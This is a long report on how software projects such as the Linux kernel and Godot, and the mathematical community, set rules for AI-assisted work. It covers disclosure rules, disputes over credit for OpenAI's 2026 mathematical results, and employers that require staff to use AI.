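Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, started with a similar condition but dropped part of it within a year. At a summit in late 2025, maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) describes the resulting rules, released with Linux 7.0.

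Anyone who submits a Linux kernel patch adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to contribute it. *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents to add this line because only a human can legally certify it. The person who signs must review the generated code, check that it complies with the licence and take full responsibility for it. AI assistants must never send anything themselves, and one that finds a non-trivial bug must try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and report what it couldn't test.

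The disclosure rule was less successful. Contributors originally had to name the AI tool and model version in an "Assisted-by" line. In July 2026, Christian Brauner proposed shortening this to "LLM", arguing that the line gave software companies free advertising. Corbet (2026) asked in *coding-assistants* whether the shorter form would satisfy a maintainer who had been deleting the labels.

Other developers doubted that any label could work. In an earlier exchange in the mailing-list thread *coding-assistants*, Vlastimil Babka argued that contributors can simply deny having used AI, since nobody can prove it, so the rule penalises only people who tell the truth. Disclosure can indeed count against a patch, because the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* allows maintainers to give AI-assisted patches extra scrutiny, review them later than others or reject them outright.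 Laurent Pinchart replied to Babka that hiding AI use has consequences too, because kernel development depends on trust and maintainers will demand more from someone who deceives them.

By October the evidence supported Babka. Only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the upcoming Linux 7.3 had the label, while developers believed that AI use was much more common, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Some contributors hadn't heard of the rule and others ignored it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer who had defended the label in July, now supported dropping it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, mocked the idea of restricting AI by suggesting that developers should also give up compilers to prove they understand their programs. At a summit in Prague on 8 October, maintainers agreed to drop the label, and the current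 documentation no longer mentions it.

They still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the accompanying cover letter rather than the permanent record. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that developers will no longer be able to trace serious defects to AI. That is a loss in principle, but most AI users left the label off, so it was a poor guide to where the AI code was. The post also warns that mixing unmarked AI code with human code could make the kernel's copyleft licence unenforceable in the United States, where purely AI-generated material gets no copyright. This looks overstated, because human-written code keeps its protection when someone adds AI code beside it, though it could get harder to show which parts people wrote.

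Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that a few days after the summit, Torvalds submitted ten patches that Anthropic's Claude Code had written under his direction. They addressed an old slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file, and he ran the speed tests himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which things run, and Torvalds passed further development to a colleague who had worked on the problem before. A responsible author improves the code that reaches reviewers but doesn't replace them, since even Torvalds, who is as well placed as almost anyone to answer for kernel code, still needed them.

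### Godot, between a condition and a ban

On 24 June 2026, the developers of the game engine Godot still allowed limited AI use. Pull requests that disclosed AI use made up 1.27% of those merged in recent releases, according to Outlook Respawn's *Godot Draws Clear Line on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). On 30 June, the developers announced much stricter rules that came close to a ban.

Godot (2026) now requires humans to write all code. Contributors may use AI for menial tasks, such as completing a line or finding and replacing text, and must disclose any help with writing code. They may not use it to write substantial pieces of code or messages to maintainers, except to translate something a person wrote. Godot already bans autonomous agents automatically. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests also needs permission before adding a feature or reorganising a lot of code, whether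 or not they use AI.

Godot's reasons are close to LLVM's. It has too few reviewers, wants their comments to train future maintainers, and wants contributors who can take responsibility for their code and fix it later. But Godot is less trusting of people who use AI. LLVM gives them a chance to show that they understand their code, while Godot says that it "can't trust heavy users of AI" to understand theirs well enough to fix it.

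That's unfair to a careful programmer like Ana, whom Godot would turn away. It may still make sense for a project with a long backlog, because telling Ana apart from a careless contributor takes reviewing time that Godot lacks. Godot says it will reconsider as the tools change.

### Whether anyone can check the condition

Opponents of AI can fairly say that conditions on AI use are no easier to enforce than a ban. EFF rejects a ban because people would use AI anyway, but people can just as easily ignore its disclosure rule. A reviewer can test whether contributors understand their code by asking questions, but reviews mostly take place in writing, and a model can write good answers for them.

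The two rules differ more when someone breaks them. Suppose a contributor hides the AI use but understands the patch and is ready to fix it. A project that allows AI on condition that a human answers for the work loses some information, as Linux did, but it still has what it mainly wanted, an author who can look after the code. A project that bans AI on principle has accepted what it meant to keep out. Maintainers also learn over time who repairs their own mistakes, which is harder to fake than one conversation. That doesn't help with a stranger's first pull request, which Godot's limit on newcomers addresses.

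Mathematicians could run a stricter test, since they regularly explain their work in person. A seminar audience can interrupt, ask for an example and see whether the speaker can give one. Weinreich's proposal for claiming co-ownership of a theorem relies on this kind of demonstration. Testing authors this way would take too long for most papers, but a hiring committee might find it worthwhile.

### Answering for work that nobody can follow

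Enthusiastic users of AI object instead that responsibility becomes a formality when the work is too long or difficult for anyone to follow. In June, the mathematician David Bachman raised this problem in *The Leiden Declaration*. He imagined a proof of the Riemann hypothesis 10 billion lines long, which a machine could check but no human could read in a lifetime, and complained that the declaration offered little guidance on whether to accept it.

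The actual proof arrived five months later and was 17 million lines long. Someone reading 300 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need about 28 years to read it. Nobody can answer for this proof if that means having checked every step.

Even when Lean checks the steps of a proof, a person can still answer for whether the formal statement matches the theorem, where the ideas came from and what the central argument is. The declaration's suggestion of a human description is consistent with this. Lean checks the steps more reliably than any author could, so mathematicians lose little certainty by relying on it. But they may lose understanding, and having a person sign for the work won't restore it.

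Programmers can't leave the checking to a machine so easily, because most software has tests but no formal proof. If an agent writes more code than its user can read, the user is vouching for code that no person or machine has fully checked. The duty to read therefore matters more in software, even though a human-readable explanation may be worth more in mathematics. LLVM's advice to keep contributions small is a practical answer, though it gives up some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

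### Credit for earlier work

Bachman also thinks the declaration fails to solve the attribution problem it describes. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but usually not the results behind those. If a human proves theorem A, an AI uses A to prove B, and another AI uses B to prove C, the paper on C will cite only B, even if it follows this practice perfectly. If AI produces most new theorems, human work will be more and more steps removed from new results and collect fewer citations, although those results still depend on it.

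Even without AI, mathematicians eventually stop citing the older results their work builds on. Nobody expects a modern paper to cite Euclid, for example. But this normally takes decades, by which time the author has had a career. If AI adds several layers of new results in a year, people could stop citing a young mathematician's theorem before the next job application. Careful citation, the declaration's main remedy, fixes missing references but doesn't solve this problem.

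Bachman would accept some loss of credit in exchange for faster progress, since he sees mathematics as the common product of humanity. He would rather change how the profession recognises human contributions and awards tenure than try to preserve the present system. The drafters would accept slower results to protect their values, which include human credit. Disclosure rules are compatible with either view, but they don't determine how much weight a hiring committee should give to a theorem that a machine could have proved.

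## The case for adopting AI and redefining the job

Mathematicians who have embraced AI would give much less credit for a theorem a machine could have proved, and more for other kinds of work. Programmers who have embraced it take a similar view of writing code by hand. Both groups expect people to use these tools whatever the professions decide, so they want colleagues to learn the tools and move to work that keeps its value.

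Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that it is "totally untenable" to ask people not to solve open problems with AI. He was writing three days after OpenAI's mass release of papers in October. He says the objectors haven't explained how restraint would serve the public rather than their own careers. In his view, anyone may work on an open problem, even a company that mathematicians hate, and nobody could enforce restraint once anyone with a ChatGPT or Claude subscription has the same capabilities.

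The first point is unfair to Scholze and Weinreich, who fear for people's habits of thought and for civilisation. Aaronson partly shares their fear for civilisation, and wants mathematicians to press AI companies over the pace of progress. The point about enforcement is stronger, but it is an argument only against a general ban. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) of MIT write that "there is no button to opt out" of the transformation, yet they respect colleagues who don't use AI, whom they call "AI-vegan".

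Aaronson has accepted a smaller role for himself. A week after the Navier-Stokes announcement, he wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that he no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem, and that if he proves one, it will be for enjoyment or edification. He wrote in the same post that humans are "forevermore dethroned" as the main provers of theorems, a line Quanta Magazine quoted in *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026).

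### Avigad's argument for owning AI

Jeremy Avigad directs the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, which helps mathematicians adopt the new tools. In March 2026, before AI had settled any of the year's famous problems, his essay *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* predicted that AI would soon prove theorems better than people can. He based this prediction on two recent episodes.

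In the first, a group of mostly early-career researchers was translating a celebrated proof by Maryna Viazovska into Lean. The theorem gives the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions. The group welcomed AI contributions, including some from a company called Math Inc. Then the company stopped communicating and used its agent, Gauss, to finish the job alone. Nobody had doubted the theorem, so Avigad considers the finished formalisation close to worthless in itself. The group had wanted to understand the proof better and build reusable libraries, whereas AI-written formal proofs tend to be wordy and narrow. The researchers feared that nobody would bother to improve the code once the company had declared the project done. Math Inc. has since cooperated over credit and promised to help revise the code.

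The second episode was First Proof, the test whose funding Weinreich criticised. In February, eleven mathematicians posted ten problems from their own research. Each problem had an unpublished proof of about five pages. Two commercial systems did badly on the problems, but Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, solved six.

Avigad then asks why universities employ mathematicians at all. One reason is that some students enjoy mathematics enough to major in it, and they may enjoy it less if it comes to mean asking a machine questions. A bigger reason is that engineering, business and other departments send their students to mathematics courses. Those students will use AI at work, so courses that don't teach them to solve problems with it may lose enrollment. Avigad takes little comfort in the survival of professional chess players after chess engines arrived, which colleagues often mention. Schools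 don't make children play chess for thirteen years, and few people can make a living teaching it.

Avigad's remedy is for mathematicians to "own" AI instead of fighting it. He argues that they should help to deploy the technology, shape it for their purposes and teach students to use it without losing their mathematical intuition. He also asks whether it would be so bad if AI helped to prove Goldbach's conjecture. It probably wouldn't be, but his account of who pays for mathematicians suggests that such proofs won't save many jobs, though courses that teach engineers to get reliable results from AI might.

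### The work that remains for mathematicians

Roman Sauer was stunned to find one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's October solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer warned that mathematicians who retreat to whatever they currently regard as human qualities will see their role shrink. He wants them to "radically expand" their view of what a mathematician is and does.

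Sauer's warning applies to some lists of safe jobs that mathematicians have since drawn up. According to Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects people to remain essential for identifying promising questions, providing key ideas, judging whether AI's results are reliable, developing understanding and putting discoveries to use. Providing key ideas already looks like the least secure of these roles, given that Sauer called the solutions that used his trick "deeply creative".

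Choosing questions looks safer from automation than proving theorems. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, contrasts an age of "proof scarcity", when hard proofs were rare and mathematicians built careers on producing them, with the present "proof abundance". Brune and van Erven (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft vision for Dutch mathematics, conclude from this that imagination is now the main bottleneck. When proofs are easy to produce, a mathematician can ask whether a theorem still holds under weaker assumptions, or what related results are true, and has to decide which answers deserve attention.

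Mathematicians can also direct teams of agents. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which makes statistical predictions about algebraic objects called class groups. A team of agents running an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems (Radar Digital, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, 2026).

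Agents can write formal proofs too, as Gauss did, but somebody has to decide which definitions belong in a shared library and whether they fit the rest of it. Explaining AI's proofs may take even more work. One of the October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is impractical to get even a slightly better approximation than the standard method gives. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. According to Aaronson, she found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI. When she asked OpenAI's Astra for the basic properties of one component, it pieced them together from claims scattered through the text. She suspects that a more natural proof exists, but finding it would be a research project in itself.

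### Meetings about the profession's future

In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, urged its president to declare an AI "emergency". The Oxford mathematicians Ben Green and Jon Keating convened a meeting to look for a "constructive path" (Luckhurst, 2026, *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*). On 29 October, about 300 people filled a lecture hall at the Society's London headquarters to attend, and at least 700 more followed online. Green opened the meeting by saying that a golden age of mathematics was possible but "much of what we value is under threat" (Plus Maths, *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*).

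Speakers discussed using AI to discover and verify proofs, and what this means for publishing, recognition and early-career researchers. The Royal Society says its summary note reflects a range of views on how mathematicians might respond, in a description reproduced in the blog post *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (Number 10 2026).

A smaller meeting a week earlier had produced more detailed proposals. The 32 mathematicians behind Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) want the profession to stop placing most value on the first proof of a result, especially when AI can supply one with little work. They would give credit for:

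- turning a verified AI proof of an important result into readable mathematics
- posing new questions and opening new research directions
- formalising results and maintaining shared libraries
- finding a proof independently, even if AI has found one too

Job applicants could submit explanatory videos alongside their papers. Departments might also accept research statements that leave out future plans, presumably because few applicants can predict what will still be worth doing in a year. The group also wants to keep room for mathematicians who don't use AI.

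### Programmers who direct agents

Many programmers changed how they worked before most mathematicians had to. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in January 2026 that in about a month he had gone from writing roughly 80% of his code by hand, with autocomplete, to leaving 80% of it to agents. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, argued the same month in *Don't fall into the anti-AI hype* (2026) that writing the code yourself no longer makes sense for most projects, except for fun. He finds it more interesting to work out what to build and how. Both are experienced programmers who have less to prove by writing code themselves than a beginner does.

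In a hypothetical example, an online shop wants customers to be able to cancel an order within 30 minutes. A programmer used to spend most of the afternoon writing the code. Now she first has to specify whether the 30 minutes run from the order or from the payment, and what happens if the warehouse has already packed the parcel. An agent then writes the code and tests, and every test passes. Reviewing them, she notices that no test covers a customer who clicks "cancel" twice. She adds one, and it shows that the code would refund the customer twice. The agent can fix this in a minute, but only because she thought to test for it.

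Surveys suggest that programmers don't always do this checking. Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for a report it published in January 2026. The developers estimated that AI had generated or helped with 42% of the code they committed. Although 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Sonar profits from worry about bad code, but the gap is wide enough to matter even if the survey exaggerates it.

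Developers' opinions of AI tools had also worsened as use spread. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about 60% viewed the tools favourably, down from over 70% in the two previous years. More distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%), and 31% used agents. Agents have improved a great deal since both surveys, so these figures probably understate how many developers use them now, and trust may have changed too. Karpathy expects AI to divide programmers who mainly liked writing code from those who mainly liked building things. The second group can do more of what they enjoy, while the first has to supervise a machine that writes the code for them.

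### Ken Ono's talk at Berkeley

Two days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, Ken Ono spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Ono, a number theorist, had left academia for the AI start-up Axiom Math. He told them, "You need to brace," and said they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed or one very different from what they expected.

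The audience was angry, and Quanta Magazine reports that Ono couldn't get through a slide without more questions. One student wasn't sure what the takeaway was. Ono promised that the profession would try its "very best" to prevent such a bleak outcome. Another student, visibly shaking, asked, "What are you doing? What is your 'very best'?" The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out that the article doesn't include Ono's reply and wanted to know what it was.

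The students in one room were angry two days after a shock, which doesn't show that Ono was wrong. But they were asking a reasonable question, and telling them to "brace" doesn't answer it. Someone who tells young people to adapt needs to say which skills to learn and who will hire for them. It can't have helped that Ono had already moved to an AI company.

### Whether AI will take the new roles too

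One objection to redefining the job is that AI may soon do the redefined job too. Pagano guided a team of agents in December, but most of OpenAI's October results had each needed only one prompt to one agent. If models need less guidance every few months, the job of directing them could be short-lived. Moshkovitz also already uses one model to explain another's proof.

Etingof and Gerovitch concede that AI may eventually become better than people even at choosing questions. But they argue that mathematics exists to expand human knowledge and understanding as well as to produce theorems, and that mathematicians will still have to interpret it for everyone else. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman of Princeton argues that however capable AI becomes, it can help people evaluate questions but cannot decide what matters to them. Critics accuse mathematicians of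 moving the goalposts when they stop prizing proofs. Braverman replies that this is their job, much as it would be an appraiser's job to mark down gold if someone discovered alchemy.

It seems right that people keep the authority to decide what they value, but they don't need a salary to exercise it. Music lovers decide which music matters to them, and few are paid for it. Braverman answers that a community's judgement is credible only if plenty of its members actively do mathematics, and that society needs mathematically trained people in government and industry to stay in charge of its machines. The US academic research community is small, at about 8,000 people. These points make a good case for teaching a lot of mathematics, but a weaker one for any particular number of research posts.

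Programmers can't use Braverman's reply as easily, because their customers decide what the software should do. The shop will always have to say what it wants, but an agent could ask it good questions about payment times and packed parcels directly. A programmer would then be useful mainly for noticing when the agent had missed something.

### Who can afford to redefine the job

Redefining the job also favours people who are already employed. Aaronson can prove theorems for pleasure from now on, but admits in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that he no longer has any idea what to tell his graduate students about careers. Braverman reassures mathematicians that their years of training gave them the judgement they now need, but this is less reassuring to students, who haven't had that training and may struggle to find funding for it. Henry Bradford, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts,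 worries that bright young people will lose the incentive to put in the effort, and wants mathematicians to agree on a realistic way for them to establish themselves.

Adopters have started to propose new ways of evaluating mathematicians. Etingof and Gerovitch would give less weight in hiring to papers and more to talks, discussion, oral examination, mentoring and collaborative work, which are harder to fake with AI. Harvard CMSA makes early-career mathematicians a priority for training and funding, and admits that new ways of evaluating them may temporarily mean more work for faculty. AI can also check and develop a newcomer's good ideas without a famous supervisor. But a student who spends two years writing a clear account of a machine's proof is betting that departments will change their criteria in time, much like a postdoc who abstains from AI.

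In programming, newcomers run into difficulty earlier. Agents are good at the small, well-specified tasks that beginners used to learn from, and the remaining work of specifying and reviewing requires the experience those tasks provided. Karpathy noticed that his ability to write code by hand was slowly weakening. He can still read code well enough to spot an agent's mistakes because he spent years writing it.

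## The case for organising against companies and employers

Tasmin Chu, the Caltech student who wants a moratorium on asking models for new theorems, accepts some uses of AI. In her August 2026 essay, *Mathematicians need to act*, she imagines a field whose members have failed for 80 years to prove a famous conjecture. If 60% of them want to try language models on it, she sees nothing wrong with going ahead, although she might be in the other 40%. Astronomers do something similar when they pool money for a telescope. But she is angry that AI companies now make such decisions for mathematicians.

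People who want to organise against the companies generally care less about the tool than about who controls it and on what terms. A programmer can enjoy working with coding agents and still object to an employer who counts how often she uses one. This position overlaps somewhat with refusing to use AI, since the Association for Human Mathematics is also a form of collective action, but many organisers want better terms rather than no AI.

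### Why one person's restraint changes little

Chu's fear of sharing unfinished ideas shows why mathematicians might need to act together. Another mathematician would need three to six months to write up the roughly 70-page proof she is working on, and colleagues would think badly of anyone who took it from a student. But she estimates that a leading model could write it up for about $200.

If everyone in her field agreed not to use models this way, they could all keep talking openly. But each of them could gain a paper by breaking the agreement, and anyone who held back alone would lose papers to those who didn't. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each person's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Workers have traditionally dealt with it by forming unions, and Chu points to how union members shun people who work through a strike.

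However, an agreement among mathematicians doesn't bind OpenAI. To get anything from the companies, mathematicians have to withhold something the companies want. Chu says they could withhold their labour in checking proofs and polishing write-ups, their willingness to take jobs, and the prestige they lend to AI products. Lean has since taken over much of the checking, so mathematicians now have mainly their prestige and their willingness to take jobs to withhold.

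### Tao's lecture and the August results

Terence Tao gave a public lecture, "Mathematics in the Age of AI", on 24 July at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia (according to the programme in the Simons Foundation's *Free Public Events Will Bring the Wonder of Mathematics to Philadelphia*, 2026). He argued that mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about their goals and values (summarised in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). He has also said he wishes mathematicians would use their authority and speak up more often (reported in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*). The public barely knows what mathematicians do, and now hears about it mostly from technologists.

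Tao's call to organise was mild, but it came from someone who had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, as Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. By September he regretted the state of things and described the companies as "increasingly focused on the race to develop extremely powerful, autonomous AI technologies".

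In early August OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. It put the total cost at about $2,000 and said that nobody had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. Specialists soon disputed this, including Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University, who said that the proof about packing spheres in very high dimensions depended on an argument from his 2016 paper, which OpenAI's paper presented as its own. He called this research misconduct in Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

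Another result showed that some groups are not sofic, meaning that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a particular way. (A group is a set of objects with a rule for combining them.) Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit earlier work in the paper, but he blamed the company's publicity for ignoring that work. OpenAI reworded its claim of a decade without progress and promised small updates to the paper. It did not concede misconduct, saying that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

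Anyone can check these complaints by comparing published papers, but only OpenAI can check a later one by Andreas Thom of Dresden, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, because it concerns what the model was trained on. Thom had called the August proof "creative and at the same time elementary". In September he and Gabor Kun said they believed the model had absorbed their own ChatGPT conversations about the problem, according to a second-hand account in Torres (2026), *No. 025*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science. This remains an allegation. The relevant ideas were already in print, so their appearance in the proof doesn't show that the model got them from private conversations.

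### The Navier-Stokes dispute

The same suspicion arose on a much larger scale in September. Quanta Magazine reported that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced results on the breakdown of fluid equations 12 hours before OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof. One of their results concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Alpöge worked at Anthropic, though the pair had also used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

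In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI says it heard on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems, and later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, had a Navier-Stokes proof by 5 September, and contacted the pair the next day. It says it offered to release the results together and to recognise their priority.

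Buckmaster describes those conversations differently. He says Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's project, offered him credit and computing power if he left Alpöge's name off the paper. When Buckmaster refused, he says, Bubeck asked why he would ruin his career and added that he didn't have to be nice if Buckmaster didn't want him to be. Bubeck denies making a threat and says the offers were meant to help, according to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, a report by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻. TNW warned readers not to treat Buckmaster's claims as established, because they come from one participant in private conversations and no independent account had emerged.

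Buckmaster also suspects that OpenAI's models learned from the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. He admits he has no evidence, but considers the timing and method of OpenAI's proof highly suggestive. OpenAI told reporters that his prompts could not have influenced its system in any way. In its more guarded written account, OpenAI says that nobody at the company saw the pair's work and that its system did not access specific user data to solve the problem. But it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, although it thinks this unlikely.

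OpenAI has a decent answer to the point about method. It says it assigned separate groups of agents to all four official versions of the problem, so some would have tried Buckmaster's general approach anyway. Its agents also solved a different version of the Euler problem, without an outside force. That makes copying less likely, but training data may still have contributed, and an independent auditor would have to examine that data to find out.

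Buckmaster got public recognition of his and Alpöge's priority on their version of the Euler problem, but he did not get an audit. As TNW pointed out, researchers who use a lab's tools on unpublished work have to trust what the lab tells them about how that work is used. Universities buy many of these subscriptions, so they could demand a contract that forbids training on their researchers' drafts and lets an outsider check. A single mathematician with a research grant lacks the bargaining power to insist on that.

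### The Caltech letter and the Fields medallists

On 10 September, current and former Caltech mathematicians published an open letter about the Mathathon, a 40-hour contest that Anthropic and OpenAI were sponsoring at the university. They accused AI companies of "a campaign of scientific misinformation about the goals of mathematical research" and of leaving mathematicians to check, correct and sometimes refute AI results without pay or credit. OpenAI's Dan Roberts announced the same day that the company would withdraw as a sponsor, as McKay (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech 'Mathathon'*. He acknowledged that AI's progress was disruptive and said OpenAI wanted to talk more with mathematicians.

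The letter therefore had a quick effect, though perhaps on the wrong target. The Mathathon asked 100 teams how to use AI responsibly to increase human understanding of mathematics. Teams had to publish their whole process, including failed attempts, and judges would assess whether they understood their results. Mathematicians soon asked the labs for much the same openness.

The statement by 25 Fields medallists, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), came out a day later, and Tao posted it on his blog. It explains why mathematicians value famous problems so highly. A solution used to be a reliable sign that somebody had found a new idea, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify for years, until it reached a textbook that students could follow. The medallists fear that companies which treat problems as a benchmark will use them up without producing the understanding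 that used to come with the answers. They also complain of hurried announcements that omit earlier work, and they argue that AI's ideas will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians are willing to develop them.

That last argument implies a threat, but the medallists didn't say they would stop. They named no company and asked only that mathematicians, AI companies and society address the problem urgently. Tao regretted that they hadn't taken time to consult more widely. The statement attracted more than 7,000 signatures in a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). The lack of specific demands probably helped, but it also made the statement easy for a company to welcome without changing anything.

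Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted in one of those responses that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argued that mathematicians have changed their idea of understanding before. The classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, and a "village" of mathematicians could interpret AI's proofs in the same way. This is plausible, but the medallists' complaint was partly about who would pay for this work.

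### What the Advisory Group asked for

OpenAI's reply to the medallists led to the year's most detailed negotiation. The company approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board. They instead agreed with OpenAI to set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), and invited others to join, according to AGMAI. Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers, who had publicly declined to sign the medallists' statement, and Martin Hairer, who had signed it.

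When the group went public on 21 September, many mathematicians suspected that OpenAI controlled it. Hairer (2026) replied in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that only members took part in its discussions, that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provided its technical support, and that members had signed nothing limiting what they could say beyond ordinary confidentiality. Timing limited the group more than any lack of independence. The day it went public, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that its internal model had already solved more than 100 long-standing problems. The group could still influence how OpenAI released the solutions, but not whether it attempted the problems.

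The group asked mathematicians for their views and received over 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, it accepted that labs might ignore its advice to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and asked any that did to release significant results as soon as possible. It said an employee who fully understands a proof should submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as any mathematician would. It set out a longer list of duties for proofs that nobody yet understands. OpenAI released its 722 papers a week later, and they met some of these requests better than others.

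| What AGMAI asked of the labs | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Released results from a private model |
| Deposit papers in scholarly repositories that no AI lab controls | Posted them on GitHub |
| Write readable papers that cite all related ideas | Produced papers of very uneven quality |
| Supply formal proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean code with about 45% of the papers |
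| Publish the time and cost of each result | Gave an average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| Disclose how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Tried about 4,000 problems and reported progress on 372 |
| Pay for work on human understanding, through existing non-profits | Promised to fund workshops and pledged $5 million to a mathematics foundation |

OpenAI pledged the $5 million ten days after the release, and Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) connects the pledge to the backlash. Divided among the 372 groups of papers, it comes to about $13,400 each, which might pay a doctoral student for a few months. The sum is substantial for mathematics but far too small to fund working through the whole release. The group wanted existing non-profits with established procedures, rather than the labs or the group itself,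 to decide how to spend such funds.

It also suggested that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians fair access to powerful models than by solving the problems themselves, a suggestion Matteo Capucci (2026) liked. This request is about who controls access to the models, and granting it would be costly for a company whose advantage is having a better model than anyone else.

### Wilton's criticism of the October release

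Henry Wilton, who works in geometric group theory, cared about more than a dozen of the problems on OpenAI's list. In a reaction Proofs and Prompts collected two days after the release, he called it "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for". He regards open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, which gives the field long-term goals and a way to measure progress. In his view, OpenAI used up hundreds of them in one day to further its financial interests.

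Wilton also objected to how OpenAI released its results. It named no authors and sent nothing to journals, so it bypassed the people who normally check and explain new work. He said the company had not disclosed how it chose the problems or how often its attempts failed. The reported total of 4,000 attempts is only a partial answer, because it doesn't show whether the failed problems were harder than the solved ones. He also thought it unjust that the company's valuable models had learned to reason from papers that mathematicians had shared for free.

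Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had withdrawn the three papers with the sign error within 24 hours. Three is a small share of 722, and mathematicians expect each other to correct errors promptly. But other people had to work out which papers were sound, and Wilton expected the full checking to take months.

Wilton's argument about open problems is weaker if it means that mathematicians own them. Mathematicians publish problems hoping that somebody will solve them, and they have never required outsiders to ask permission. Xiaolei Wu, whose reaction appears alongside Wilton's, found that OpenAI had settled almost all the major open problems in his field, and many people there wanted to know the answers. Wilton's objection to the speed of the release is stronger. If OpenAI had released the same papers over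 two years, with a named person answering questions about each batch, mathematicians would have learned the same theorems and had time to adjust their students' projects.

### Employers who require AI

Mathematicians can at least choose whether to use AI themselves. Chu mentions a friend in software engineering who could not keep his job if he gave up ChatGPT. Chu says much of that job is now reading and maintaining poor AI-generated code.

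Employers began explicitly requiring staff to use AI in 2025. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told staff in an April memo that using AI was now "a baseline expectation". Shopify would ask about it in performance reviews, and teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work. In June Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer tools division, had told managers that using AI was "no longer optional" and should count when they assessed employees.

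Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, went further. In an August 2025 podcast with John Collison of Stripe, he said he had given engineers until the end of the week to start using the AI coding tools that Coinbase had bought. That Saturday, he met with those who hadn't. Some had good reasons, such as having just returned from a trip, and he fired others who didn't. Armstrong called the approach heavy-handed. The engineers had failed to sign up for a tool, which falls short of deliberately refusing to use it. Armstrong's is the only detailed account of what happened.

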